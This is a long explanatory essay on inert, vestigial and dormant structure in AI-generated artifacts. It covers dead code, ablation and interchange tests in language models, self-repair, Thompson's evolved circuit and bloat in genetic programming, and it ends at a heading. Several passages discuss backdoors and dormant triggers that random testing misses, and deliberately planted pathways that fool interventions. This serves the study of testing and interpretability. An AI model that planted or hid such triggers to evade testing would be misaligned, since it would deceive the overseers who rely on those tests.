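# Vestigial and Inert Structure in AI-Generated Artifacts and What It Reveals

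## What it means for a part to do nothing

An *inert part* of an artifact is a part whose removal changes nothing that the tester measures, on the inputs the tester tried. An artifact here is anything that an automated search or a trained model produces, such as a program, a proof, a passage of reasoning or a trained neural network. Hand-written software also contains inert parts, which programmers call dead or redundant code.

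The Python function below has several parts that might count as doing nothing. It calculates a taxi fare, 3 euros plus 2 euros per kilometre, from a distance in whole kilometres and a four-digit customer code.

```python
def fare(km, code):
    if km < 0:
        return 0
    if km < 0:                      # the same check again
        return 0
    total = 3 + 2 * km + km - km    # "+ km - km" cancels out
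    per_km = total / km             # no later line uses this
    if total < 0:                   # never true at this point
        total = 0
    if code == 7391:                # true for one code in 10,000
        total = 0
    return total
```

The function gives a fare of 23 euros for a ten-kilometre ride, and a much shorter version without the following code would give the same fare. The second `if km < 0` repeats a check that has already handled every negative distance. The next line adds `km` and then subtracts it. The function stores the price per kilometre in a variable that it never reads. The branch under the check on `total` never runs, because by then `km` is at least zero and `total` is at least 3.

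The check for code 7391, by contrast, makes the ride free when that code is entered and has no effect for the other 9,999 possible codes. A part like this, which has no effect on ordinary inputs but acts on rare ones, is a *dormant part*, and it counts as inert only until someone tries the rare input.

Two further terms describe a part's past. Suppose an earlier version of `fare` subtracted a discount, and the check on `total` stopped the fare from going negative. If someone later removed the discount but left the check, the check is a *vestigial part*, one that once helped, or at least once accompanied success, and stayed after it stopped mattering. Suppose also that the programmer copied the pricing formula from a program that printed receipts, and the `per_km` line came along in the same block. That line never helped in `fare`, so it is a *by-product*, an inert part that arrived together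 with something useful. The function would look exactly the same if the check had been copied and the price per kilometre had once been used. Running the function can distinguish inert parts from active ones, but distinguishing vestigial parts from by-products requires some evidence about how the function was developed.

### Which inputs, and which measurement

The `per_km` line stops the program with an error when someone asks for the price of a zero-kilometre ride, because Python tries to divide 3 by 0. The line is an unplanned dormant part, since it has no use but does have an effect at exactly one distance. A tester who never tries zero will call it inert and be right about the inputs tried.

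Even with more testing, a thousand customer codes picked at random will miss 7391 about nine times in ten. A reader can see the condition in a function this short, but a network with billions of numerical settings has no such line to read.

Whether a part does nothing also depends on what counts as a part. Removing `+ km` alone lowers the ten-kilometre fare to 13, but removing `+ km - km` together changes nothing. By contrast, either copy of the duplicated check can be removed without effect, but removing both raises the fare for a distance of −1 from 0 to 1 euro. A distance of −5 still produces 0, but only because the check on `total`, which no input could trigger before, now takes effect. An ablation, the removal or disabling of a part to see what changes, therefore tests that part only in combination with the parts that remain.

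Whether a part does nothing also depends on what we measure. The unused division takes a little time on every call and its result uses a little memory, so it is not inert if we measure running time, even where the fares agree. Sometimes the neglected measurement is the important one. Careful programmers working in C have their programs overwrite a password with zeros before releasing its memory, so that an attacker who later reads that memory finds nothing. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, delete such writes to save time because no later line of the program reads the zeros. The password then stays in memory, a problem that Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017) studied in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*. The C standard permits the deletion because a program's meaning, as the standard defines it, does not include the contents of memory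 the program can no longer reach.

Developers knew of the problem and had invented ways to keep the compiler from recognising the wipe. One was to put it in a separately compiled file, but if somebody switches on an optimisation that examines all the files together, the compiler can again identify the wipe as useless and remove it. Of the eleven security projects that Yang and colleagues examined, four relied on techniques that could fail and another four did not use their wiping function consistently. Whether the wipe does anything depends on what is being measured, since it has no effect on the program's output but is essential for limiting what a thief can recover.

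### What a part does now and why it is there

Philosophers of biology have argued over a closely related distinction for half a century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), Robert Cummins took the function of a part to be its contribution to some capacity of the whole. The heart, for example, pumps blood, which helps the body deliver oxygen to its tissues. Larry Wright had earlier looked for the effect that explains why the part is there, and Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied that idea to a history of natural selection. A part can easily have a function on the first account that it lacks on the second. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not why people have noses. Some philosophers keep both notions, using one to explain how a trait contributes to what an organism can do and the other to explain why the trait is there. This seems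 sensible for artifacts made by AI.

A vestigial organ evolved for an effect it no longer has. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) write in *Sex and Death* that the human appendix evolved because it housed bacteria that break down cellulose, and that it no longer adds to anyone's fitness. Darwin, in *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection*, compared such organs to silent letters, which are useless in pronunciation but give a clue to a word's origin. Biologists have had to stop calling some organs vestigial after finding functions they had missed. The standard image for a by-product is the spandrel, which Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed from architecture in 1979. Setting a dome on rounded arches creates tapering triangular spaces between the arches, whether or not the builder wants them. Artists may later cover these spaces with mosaics that fit so well that the spaces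 seem to have been made for them. A part's current use is therefore weak evidence that it was made for that use.

### How AI artifacts come about

An *evolutionary search* starts with a population of candidates, varies them at random, gives each a score called its fitness, and builds the next generation mainly from those that scored well. Genetic programming is the version in which the candidates are programs. Selection depends only on fitness, so code that does nothing doesn't affect a program's chance of being selected unless the score penalizes length.

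A *neural network* consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on a single number, its *activation*. A *language model* is a large network that is first trained to predict the next word of existing text. Its weights start out random. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then moves every weight a small step in that direction.

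Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers often train this reasoning with *outcome reward*, which scores only the final result. In one widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Because the individual steps are not scored, a pointless sentence in a successful attempt can become more likely along with the rest.

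It is obvious that an evolved program came out of a search. A trained network looks like a different sort of thing, because gradient descent calculates its next step where evolution guesses. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that the gap is narrower than that. Their procedure adds a small random number to every weight of a network and checks the loss. If the loss has not risen, the change stays. If it has risen by ΔU, the change stays with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means a stricter test. Then the procedure repeats. It never computes a gradient, and yet for small mutations each weight x follows

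dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) · ∂U/∂x + random noise,

where U is the loss and σ² the variance of the mutations. That is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2 and some jitter on top, and the jitter averages out over many runs.

Every mutation is as likely to occur as its mirror image. Downhill mutations always survive, but uphill ones sometimes fail, and fail more often on steeper slopes, so the surviving mutations lead downhill on average. The factor of one half arises because the test filters only the uphill half of the mutations.

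The exact result covers a single network in the limit of very small changes. It does not extend to populations of networks that exchange parts, so it does not show that gradient descent and genetic programming are the same method. It does justify treating training as a kind of selection, in which changes that lower the loss accumulate. If a weight is idle, meaning the loss does not depend on it, ∂U/∂x is zero and only the noise can move it. Under gradient descent without noise, such a weight stays at its random starting value unless something else in the training, such as a penalty on large weights, shifts it.

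A part of a network can also matter early in training and stop mattering later. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argued in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* that some structures in finished networks may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and that others may be side effects of training, like junk DNA. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives the example of image classifiers, which often contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Although these neurons look necessary, performance improved when researchers prevented them from forming during training. Training history alone does not settle these cases either, and Saphra does not say it does, since a causal claim still needs an intervention.

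### A record of selection, or a hiding place

One recent comparison clearly shows that an inert part can hold at least one kind of record of how the artifact was selected. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that an evolutionary method can train language models with billions of weights. In each round, the method makes thirty randomly altered copies of the model, scores them, and adds the alterations together, each weighted by its score. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained one version of a model of about four billion weights with this method and another with GRPO. The two versions reached 75.1% and 74.5% on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value.

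The evolutionary method moved the weights a total distance of 87.28 from their starting point, while GRPO moved them 1.00. GRPO left 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with under 4% for the evolutionary method. Hoy and colleagues explain most of the extra movement as a random walk. In most directions, changing the weights hardly affects the score, so selection doesn't filter out random changes and they accumulate. Their theory gives a squared distance of α²dT/N, where α is the step size, d the number of weights, T the number of rounds and N the number of copies per round. With the experiment's values (α = 0.00075, d ≈ 4 billion, T = 100, N = 30), the distance is about 87. After three more tasks and 300 more rounds, the theory gives about 173, and the measured distance was 173.00.

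So a person who had the original model and the two trained ones could tell which search had produced which, largely from drift that did next to nothing for the task. Over the four tasks, however, the evolved model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model ended at 78.3%. This suggests that some of the drift was inert only on the tasks used for selection. It was not uniformly harmful, since the evolved model scored higher on a test of following instructions. The drift identifies the search method, but it would be harder to work out from it what the search had rewarded.

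An inert part may also hide a behaviour. If a programmer added the check for code 7391 to `fare` so that an accomplice could ride free, the check is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. If the company's own staff use that code, the check is an undocumented feature. The division by zero is an accident. In all three cases, removing the suspicious lines would not change the fare for an ordinary ride with an ordinary code.

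## Testing whether a part does anything

The simplest way to test a part is to take it out, run the artifact again and compare the scores. The *effect* of a part is the score with the part minus the score without it, averaged over inputs:

effect = average over inputs x of [score of the whole on x − score without the part on x]

The score can measure whatever the tester cares about, such as the share of correct fares, the running time, or the probability a language model assigns to the right word. If the effect is close to zero, the part is probably inert for that score and those inputs.

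If removing a part leaves the average score unchanged, the part is only probably inert, because large differences on individual inputs can cancel out. Suppose a translation program has a rule that always translates "bank" as the edge of a river, and without the rule it always chooses the financial institution. If half the test sentences are about rivers and half are about money, the rule fixes as many sentences as it ruins. Its average effect is zero, although it changes the translation of every sentence containing "bank". Examining the difference on each input before averaging reveals these effects.

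### Deleting, replacing and swapping

Deleting a part often makes it look more important than it is. Suppose the `fare` function contained the line `vehicle = "taxi"`, and a later line passed `vehicle` to a printing routine that doesn't use it. Deleting the first line stops the program with an error because `vehicle` must have some value, but changing "taxi" to "boat" makes no difference.

The same thing happens in neural networks. Most language models are *transformers*, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a shared list of numbers and adds its own output to it. *Attention heads* are components that bring in information from earlier words. At the end, the model turns the list into a score, called a *logit*, for each possible next word. A higher logit makes the word more probable. Each head's output is one term in a sum, so removing a head means replacing its output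 with another value, and the obvious choice is zero.

But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value that need not be neutral for the model. A neuron whose output is always close to 5 carries almost no information about the input, but training has adjusted everything after it to work with a value near 5, so changing the output to 0 may do a lot of damage. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which cuts models down to the parts needed for one task, had to keep more parts when it zeroed the rest than when it replaced them with their averages.

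Zeroing can also err in the other direction. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, zeroed a head in the last attention layer of a small model and found that the logit of the right word sometimes rose, even where the head had been raising it. The model rescales its list of numbers to a standard size before producing logits. Without the head's contribution, the numbers were smaller overall, so the rescaling enlarged what remained.

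Replacing the part's output with a plausible value avoids some of this. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several choices. *Mean ablation* uses the part's average output, which would leave the neuron at 5. *Resample ablation* uses the part's output on another, randomly chosen input. *Optimal ablation* uses the constant that gives the model its best performance, and so measures how much performance the model loses when the part's output no longer carries any information about the input.

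None of these replacements is reliable for every part. If a neuron acts as a switch that outputs −1 half the time and +1 the other half, its average is near 0, a value the rest of the network may never have received. Resampling gives a value the neuron does produce, but in half the trials it is the wrong one, which may give later layers false information. In the other half it matches the correct value by chance, which halves the measured effect.

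An *interchange intervention* tests whether changing part of a model produces a specific predicted output, not just whether it damages performance. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as running a model on one input, the base, while setting chosen parts to the values they would have had on another input, the source. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a tester suspects that a certain group of neurons holds the sum of the first two. The tester runs 4 + 5 + 6 and records those neurons' values, then runs 1 + 2 + 3 with the recorded values substituted in. If the suspicion is right, the answer should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

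This is the strongest of the three tests because, although almost any disruption can spoil an answer, few would change it from 6 to 12 by accident, and fewer still would give the predicted result on hundreds of different pairs. But the test needs a hypothesis, and a failure refutes only that hypothesis. The neurons might instead hold the sum of the last two numbers. According to *PLOT* (2026), even a high success rate supports the proposed match on the pairs tested but doesn't prove that it is exact.

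Testers can similarly delete, garble or swap sentences in a chain of thought. They can also delete parts of a formal proof and, after each deletion, run a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, to see whether it accepts the result.

### Tests that create unfamiliar conditions

A swap can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself, even when every value comes from a normal run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge. Combining the first neuron's value from one with the second neuron's value from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle at a distance of r√2 from the origin. The same problem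 arises for nearly every shape except a box lined up with the axes.

The shift to an unusual state is often harmless because later layers don't respond to movement in that direction. In the cases that Grant and colleagues call pernicious, the unusual state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. That pathway might even produce the predicted answer, and the tester would then credit the wrong mechanism.

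Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such pathways on purpose. They added units to four language models and set each unit's threshold just above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produced, so the models behaved as before. Then they ran about 1.4 million interventions, with the pathways on and off. On a task where the model must choose "he" or "she", they used a method that searches for the most effective swap. When they trained this method on a model whose planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, those pathways supplied most of the margin in 81% to 100% of the method's successes. Measuring the distance from the altered state to its nearest natural neighbour detected the false successes less accurately than guessing.

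Liu and Chen got better results by holding the later neurons within the ranges seen in normal runs and checking whether the answer survived. This worked well except when each neuron stayed within its own range but the combination was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on abnormal activity of individual neurons. The figure was about 30% in one setting on the newer Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen had barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the answer. The risk of relying on abnormal activity may therefore be small for ordinary tests but considerable for tests that search hard for a way to succeed. This complicates testing a dormant part, because the experiment itself can be the rare input that activates it.

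### Parts that cover for each other

The duplicated check in `fare` is a small example of a backup, and a tester who removes parts one at a time will call both copies inert.

In the simplest case, either of two parts, A or B, is enough for full success, so the score is 1 if at least one is present and 0 if neither is. Deleting either part alone leaves the score at 1, but deleting both lowers it to 0. The effects of the two single deletions therefore sum to 0 and explain none of the score.

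The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, gives a more sensible answer. Add the parts one at a time in every possible order, note how much the score rises when a given part arrives, and take the average. If A arrives first, the score rises from 0 to 1. If A arrives second, B has already done the job and the score does not move. Writing V for the score with a given set of parts,

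value of A = ½ [V(A) − V(nothing)] + ½ [V(A and B) − V(B)] = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½.

B also gets ½, and the two values add up to the whole score. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies the same calculation to a network's neurons. A neuron that adds nothing to any combination of the others gets zero, and two neurons that always contribute equally get equal values.

The value has its own blind spot. If A and B are both necessary, each of them also gets ½:

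| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Score with A alone, or B alone | 1 | 0 |
| Score with both | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from deleting A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |

Only the deletion results show whether a part is necessary or a spare, so a tester needs both measurements. A part can also have a value of zero without being idle, because it may help some combinations and hurt others so that the effects average out, as with the translation rule. Calculating the value exactly requires the score for every subset of parts. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so researchers have to estimate the value from a sample of them.

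### Self-repair in language models

Language models can compensate for missing parts on a large scale. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as the sport a named athlete plays. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the logit of the winning word and how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output and let the later layers respond. In most layers the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

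When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and some late layers that normally lower the winning word's logit lowered it less. At middle depths, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Researchers who had earlier seen backup heads in GPT-2 suspected that they came from *dropout*, a training technique that switches off random units so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. But the model McGrath and colleagues tested had been trained without dropout. They warned against treating a weak ablation effect as a sign that a part is unimportant.

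They also noted that the backup is odd because it protects against damage that the model never suffers in use, and so looks like a waste of weights. Perhaps gradient descent sometimes breaks components during training, and backups help then. Nobody has shown that this conjecture is right, but if it is, some backups are vestigial in the finished model.

Rushing and Nanda later removed single heads instead of whole layers, and used a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They still found repair, but it was partial and varied widely from one token to the next, sometimes exceeding the original loss. Possibly 30% of the repair came from the final rescaling alone, which is arithmetic and involves no spare part.

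Much of the remaining recovery may come from reduced suppression of the right answer. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ...", which the model should continue with "Mary". Some heads find the right name, and others lower its logit. When the first group fails, the second has less to suppress. Gupta and colleagues did the same direct damage, 0.5 logits, to models of several sizes. In the model with 410 million weights, later parts restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. In the model with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the loss reached the output. The suppressing heads had been subtracting 1.1 logits in the small model and only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model could recover much less through reduced suppression. On this task, at least, ablation underestimates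 the contribution of parts less in bigger models.

Brakes of this kind seem to be common in undamaged models too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel some of the previous layer's output, and cancels more when that output is larger. If a tester removes one layer's output, the next layer has less to cancel, so the final answer may change little even though no other part has taken over the removed layer's role.

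Real backups also exist, and finding them takes a different experiment. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main heads that supply the correct name cut its lead over the wrong name only from 2.57 logits to 2.29. The combined contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after the removal. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

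Gong and colleagues' method measures the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once after the main heads are gone, and ranks the heads by how much the effect has grown. For a randomly chosen pair of one backup and one other head, it ranks the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best tested method that uses only the intact model. They also proved that no method that uses only the intact model can always succeed, because a fully dormant backup and a useless part can have the same activation, the same sensitivity and the same zero effect when removed, and differ only once something else has failed. However, the tester has to know which main parts to remove first.

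*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to the measurement. The standard one-part swap mixes a part's own effect with the way that effect depends on the state of other parts. In the same GPT-2 circuit, the swap either missed parts whose importance depends on others or overstated their importance.

### Rare inputs

Even a perfect removal test covers only the inputs the tester tried. Suppose removing a part has no effect in n random tests. If the part mattered on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. After 3,000 tests without an effect, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the part matters on no more than about 0.1% of inputs.

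That limit does not rule out the special case for code 7391 in `fare`, which affects 0.01% of codes. A run of 3,000 random codes would miss it about three times in four, and lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean tests. The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. An accomplice who knows the code enters it on every ride, so the special case affects 100% of that passenger's rides.

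Reading the code can do what sampling cannot, but no method of reading works for every program. Consider a function that first runs some other program and then calculates a fare:

```python
def slow_fare(program, km):
    program()              # might never finish
    return 3 + 2 * km
```

The last line matters only if `program` finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will finish, so none can decide for every program whether a given line will ever matter. *Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends the result to every question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

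The theorem rules out a universal method, but some particular cases can still be settled. Simple algebra shows that the check for a negative total in `fare` can never be triggered, and a computer can try all 10,000 customer codes in a moment. In principle, one could also test a language model with a fixed input limit on every possible input, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, which is far too many to try.

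### Thompson's tone detector

Testers usually start by diagramming how the parts connect and ruling out those with no route to the output. Thompson (1997), *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, shows how this can go wrong. Thompson used an evolutionary search to design a circuit on a real *field-programmable gate array*, a chip with a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. The experiment used one corner of the grid, 10 cells by 10, and 1,800 bits described the whole design.

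The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while each wave cycle lasts at least 100,000 nanoseconds.

The search began with 50 random designs. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the difference in average output voltage between the tones. The best design passed unchanged to the next generation, and mixed and mutated copies of the better designs filled the other 49 places. The best initial design put out 5 volts whichever tone was played. By generation 220 the best circuit was mostly copying its input, and around generation 4,100 the last stray spikes disappeared. The 5,000 generations took two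 to three weeks.

Thompson then tested which parts of the winning circuit mattered. He traced every wire that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half of the circuit. Next, a program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and measured the score again. If the score had not dropped, the program left the cell fixed and tried another. This is replacement by a constant, except that the changes accumulate. The test therefore cannot miss both cells in a pair of backups, because once the program has fixed one, fixing the other lowers the score.

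Fixing any one of certain cells in the top left corner lowered the score too little to detect above the noise, but once the program had fixed them all, the loss was quite noticeable. Thompson had to finish those cases by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change to check for occasional spikes.

Thompson describes the working circuit as using only 32 cells. Some cells that the search could not hold constant without harm, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, had no connected path to the output. Davidson (1997), in *Creatures from primordial silicon*, reported five of these in addition to the 32 and wrote that the circuit stopped working without them. Thompson's account is more measured. Holding one of the grey cells in the top left corner constant only added stray pulses or slightly delayed the output when the tone changed. Holding the one at the bottom right constant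 did severe damage. No other cell used the result it calculated, but two working connections passed through it.

Thompson suggested that the grey cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Later tests partly explained the effect. The grey cells all lie on or beside the routes of signals whose timing is critical, and changing the delays of those signals in a simulation disturbed the output in a similar way. How the circuit senses the length of a wave remained unexplained.

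So the wiring diagram was correct but left out something the circuit used, much as the C standard leaves out the memory where a password lingers. The circuit also depended partly on that particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded the winning design onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, while another design from the same final population came within 0.1% of perfect there. A cell that is safe to hold at a constant value in one corner may therefore not be safe to hold constant elsewhere on the chip.

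## Useless code in programs bred by genetic programming

Thompson's search could not add to its hundred cells, but programs in genetic programming can usually grow, and they usually do. When John Koza published the first book on the method in 1992, most of the evolved programs in it contained pieces that he could cut without changing the results. Researchers called such pieces *introns*, a term borrowed from genetics. Growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness is called *bloat*. Silva's *Controlling Bloat* (2008) describes how it uses up memory and computing time and often stops the search from progressing. Researchers agree that bloat happens, but after thirty years they still don't agree on why.

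### Breeding a formula

The most common form of genetic programming stores each program as a tree. The tree for `x*x + x` has five nodes. The plus sign is at the top, and below it are a multiplication node and an x. The multiplication node has two more x's below it. Suppose the search has to find this formula from a table of inputs and outputs, a task called *symbolic regression*.

The search starts with a population of trees, often a hundred or more, built from randomly chosen operations, variables and numbers. It runs each tree on the inputs in the table and assigns it a fitness, which is higher the closer the tree's outputs are to the right ones. Then it selects parents. In *tournament selection*, it draws a few trees at random and takes the fittest. In *fitness-proportional selection*, a tree with twice the fitness has twice the chance of becoming a parent.

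*Crossover* picks a random node in each of two parents and swaps the branches that start there. If the parents are `x*x + 3` and `x - 7`, and the cuts fall on the 3 and on the x, the children are `x*x + x`, which is the right answer, and `3 - 7`, which is useless. Because the cuts are random, crossover damages a good program far more often than it improves one. *Mutation* replaces a random branch with a new, randomly generated one. The children become the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

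### Introns in an evolved formula

After some generations the search might produce this:

```
x*x + (x + x - x) + 0*(3*x + 7)
```

The formula is correct, but it has 17 nodes where five would do. The search could replace `3*x + 7` with any other formula without changing the result, because zero times any number is zero. Researchers call this *inviable code*. The stretch `x + x - x` could be shortened to a single x, but each of the three x's affects the result, and changing the last one to a 3 would make the formula wrong. This is *unoptimised code*, like the `+ km - km` in the taxi program.

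Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, built a tool that removes both kinds. It records the output of every branch on all the training data, then replaces branches that have identical outputs with the smallest of them. In one example, it matched `X1 + X1 + X1` in one part of a tree to `3 * X1` in another. They ran genetic programming on five real-world regression problems, with 100 trees, 100 generations and no limit on depth. On average, between a third and a half of a tree determined its output.

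Merging branches whose outputs were only similar made the average tree ten to twenty times smaller, but the best trees lost nearly all the accuracy they had gained during the search. In one case, the cruder versions of this merging reduced the formula to a single node.

Even the exact version of the tool is exact only for the training data, because it treats a branch that gives zero on every training example as zero, whatever the branch would give on other inputs. Removing such a branch sometimes improves the program. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes work from 2017 in which programs that had failed on new data often succeeded after simplification. Some of the removed code had probably done nothing in training but caused errors on new inputs, which would make it a dormant part.

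Newer systems also tune the numbers in each formula, which creates introns that are harder to recognise. For example, a search may multiply a whole branch by a coefficient such as 0.00001. *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026) describes branches that fitted coefficients have effectively switched off, making a formula look much more complex than the model it expresses. Whether such a branch counts as inert depends on how precisely we measure its effect.

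### How selection changes the average size

Crossover alone does not make the average program longer. It swaps code between two parents, so the two children have the same total size as their parents. Any expected growth must therefore come from the choice of parents.

Take n programs with sizes sᵢ and fitnesses fᵢ, and write f̄ for the mean fitness. Under fitness-proportional selection, program i has a chance of fᵢ/(n f̄) of being the next parent, so

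expected size of a parent = Σ sᵢ fᵢ / (n f̄) = (mean of size × fitness) / f̄.

Subtracting the mean size of the population gives

expected change in mean size = Cov(size, fitness) / mean fitness.

The covariance, Cov, is the mean of size times fitness minus the product of the two means. It is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter. For three programs with sizes 10, 20 and 30 and fitnesses 1, 2 and 3, the mean of size times fitness is (10 + 40 + 90)/3 ≈ 46.7. The product of the means is 20 × 2 = 40. The covariance is therefore about 6.7. Dividing it by the mean fitness of 2 shows that mean program size is expected to grow by about 3.3 nodes in one generation.

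If program size and fitness are unrelated, the expected growth in size is zero. So a theory of bloat has to explain why longer programs keep having higher fitness even though their extra code does nothing.

### Hitchhiking

Useless code may spread through a population because it sits in the same branch as a good expression, and crossover copies whole branches. Tackett (1994), in *Recombination, selection, and the genetic construction of computer programs*, called this *hitchhiking*, a term already used for simpler evolutionary searches. Hitchhiking code is a by-product in the sense introduced earlier, because it never helped.

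Tackett tested the idea on an artificial problem in which the value of every expression was known. The target was a nested expression built from made-up functions called BAZ, BAR and FOO. A program scored 1 if it matched the target exactly, 0.5 if it contained the target inside something larger, and less if it contained only fragments of the target. Tackett then ranked the expressions in the population by the highest average fitness that the programs containing them ever reached.

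In one run, only two of the nine top-ranked expressions were useful. The number 3.360636 ranked first; it was useless by itself but appeared inside one of the two useful expressions. Timing did distinguish the useful expressions, since the complete target reached an average fitness of 0.5 three generations before anything else on the list.

Tackett also compared six ways of selecting and recombining programs. Over the first two or three generations, before size limits took effect, average size rose in proportion to the strength of selection. Only the set-up that ignored fitness produced no bloat. This agrees with the size equation and counts against Lee Altenberg's earlier suggestion that crossover might cause bloat without selection.

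Hitchhiking explains how idle code spreads, but it does not explain steady growth by itself, because a useful expression could also spread with very little idle code attached. Tackett pointed out that a useful expression can be part of infinitely many larger ones that do the same thing. Langdon and Poli later built a theory around a similar observation.

### Protection against crossover

Idle code might also act as padding. According to *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017), Tackett credited this theory to Andrew Singleton. If a program needs 20 nodes to do its work and has 40 nodes in all, a random cut hits a working node 20/40 = 50% of the time. If the program has 200 nodes, the chance is 20/200 = 10%. (This assumes that no working node hangs below an idle one.)

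The two programs have the same fitness, so selection favors neither, but it favors the large program's children over the small one's. Suppose both programs have the same number of children, and every child with damaged working code gets a fitness of zero. Half of the small program's children survive, and 90% of the large one's do. Ignoring the sizes of the swapped branches, the survivors average (0.5 × 40 + 0.9 × 200)/(0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 143 nodes. The parents averaged 120, so the average size has grown although no program has become better at its task.

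On this account, introns don't affect a program's output, but they do affect how many of its children work. By the same argument, compact working code is also an advantage. If the 200-node program needed only ten of its nodes to do its job, the danger would fall to 5%. Some experiments have indeed found that introns accompany shorter working parts when crossover is very destructive.

Tackett had evidence against the theory. In three of the six set-ups, each pair of parents produced ten children, and only the best two survived. This discards most damaged children early, so padding should be less valuable and programs should grow more slowly, but they grew faster. The test is partly confounded, because keeping the best two of ten is also strong selection, and stronger selection increases growth whatever the mechanism.

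Terence Soule and James Foster tried a stricter rule, under which a child replaced its parent only if it was fitter. A child that crossover had damaged could no longer enter the population, so padding should have lost its value, and growth did fall sharply. Sean Luke objected that the rule fills each generation with copies of the parents and might only delay growth. But fitness improved faster under the strict rule than under ordinary crossover, which is hard to explain if the rule merely slowed the search.

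### Removal bias

Soule then relaxed the rule so that children also survived if they were exactly as fit as their parents. Damaged children were still excluded, but programs grew again, more slowly than with ordinary crossover. In a doctoral thesis that used three test problems from different fields, Soule concluded that protection is a cause of bloat but cannot explain all of it. Soule attributed the rest to a *removal bias*.

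In the 17-node formula, the safe places to cut are the five nodes of `3*x + 7`. A cut there removes one, three or five nodes, with an average of 2.2 across the five places. The replacement branch can be any size, because its result is multiplied by zero. If the other parent is a tree of the same shape, its branches have 3.6 nodes on average, so a harmless swap adds about 1.4 nodes. Removing a larger branch usually means cutting into working code, and selection then eliminates the child.

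Soule and Robert Heckendorn later found that the damage from crossover depends on the size of the branch it removes but hardly on the size of the branch it inserts, as the theory requires. Removal bias also explains the difference between the two rules, because a harmless swap leaves fitness unchanged and so passes the relaxed rule but fails the strict one.

### Luke's experiment with inviable code

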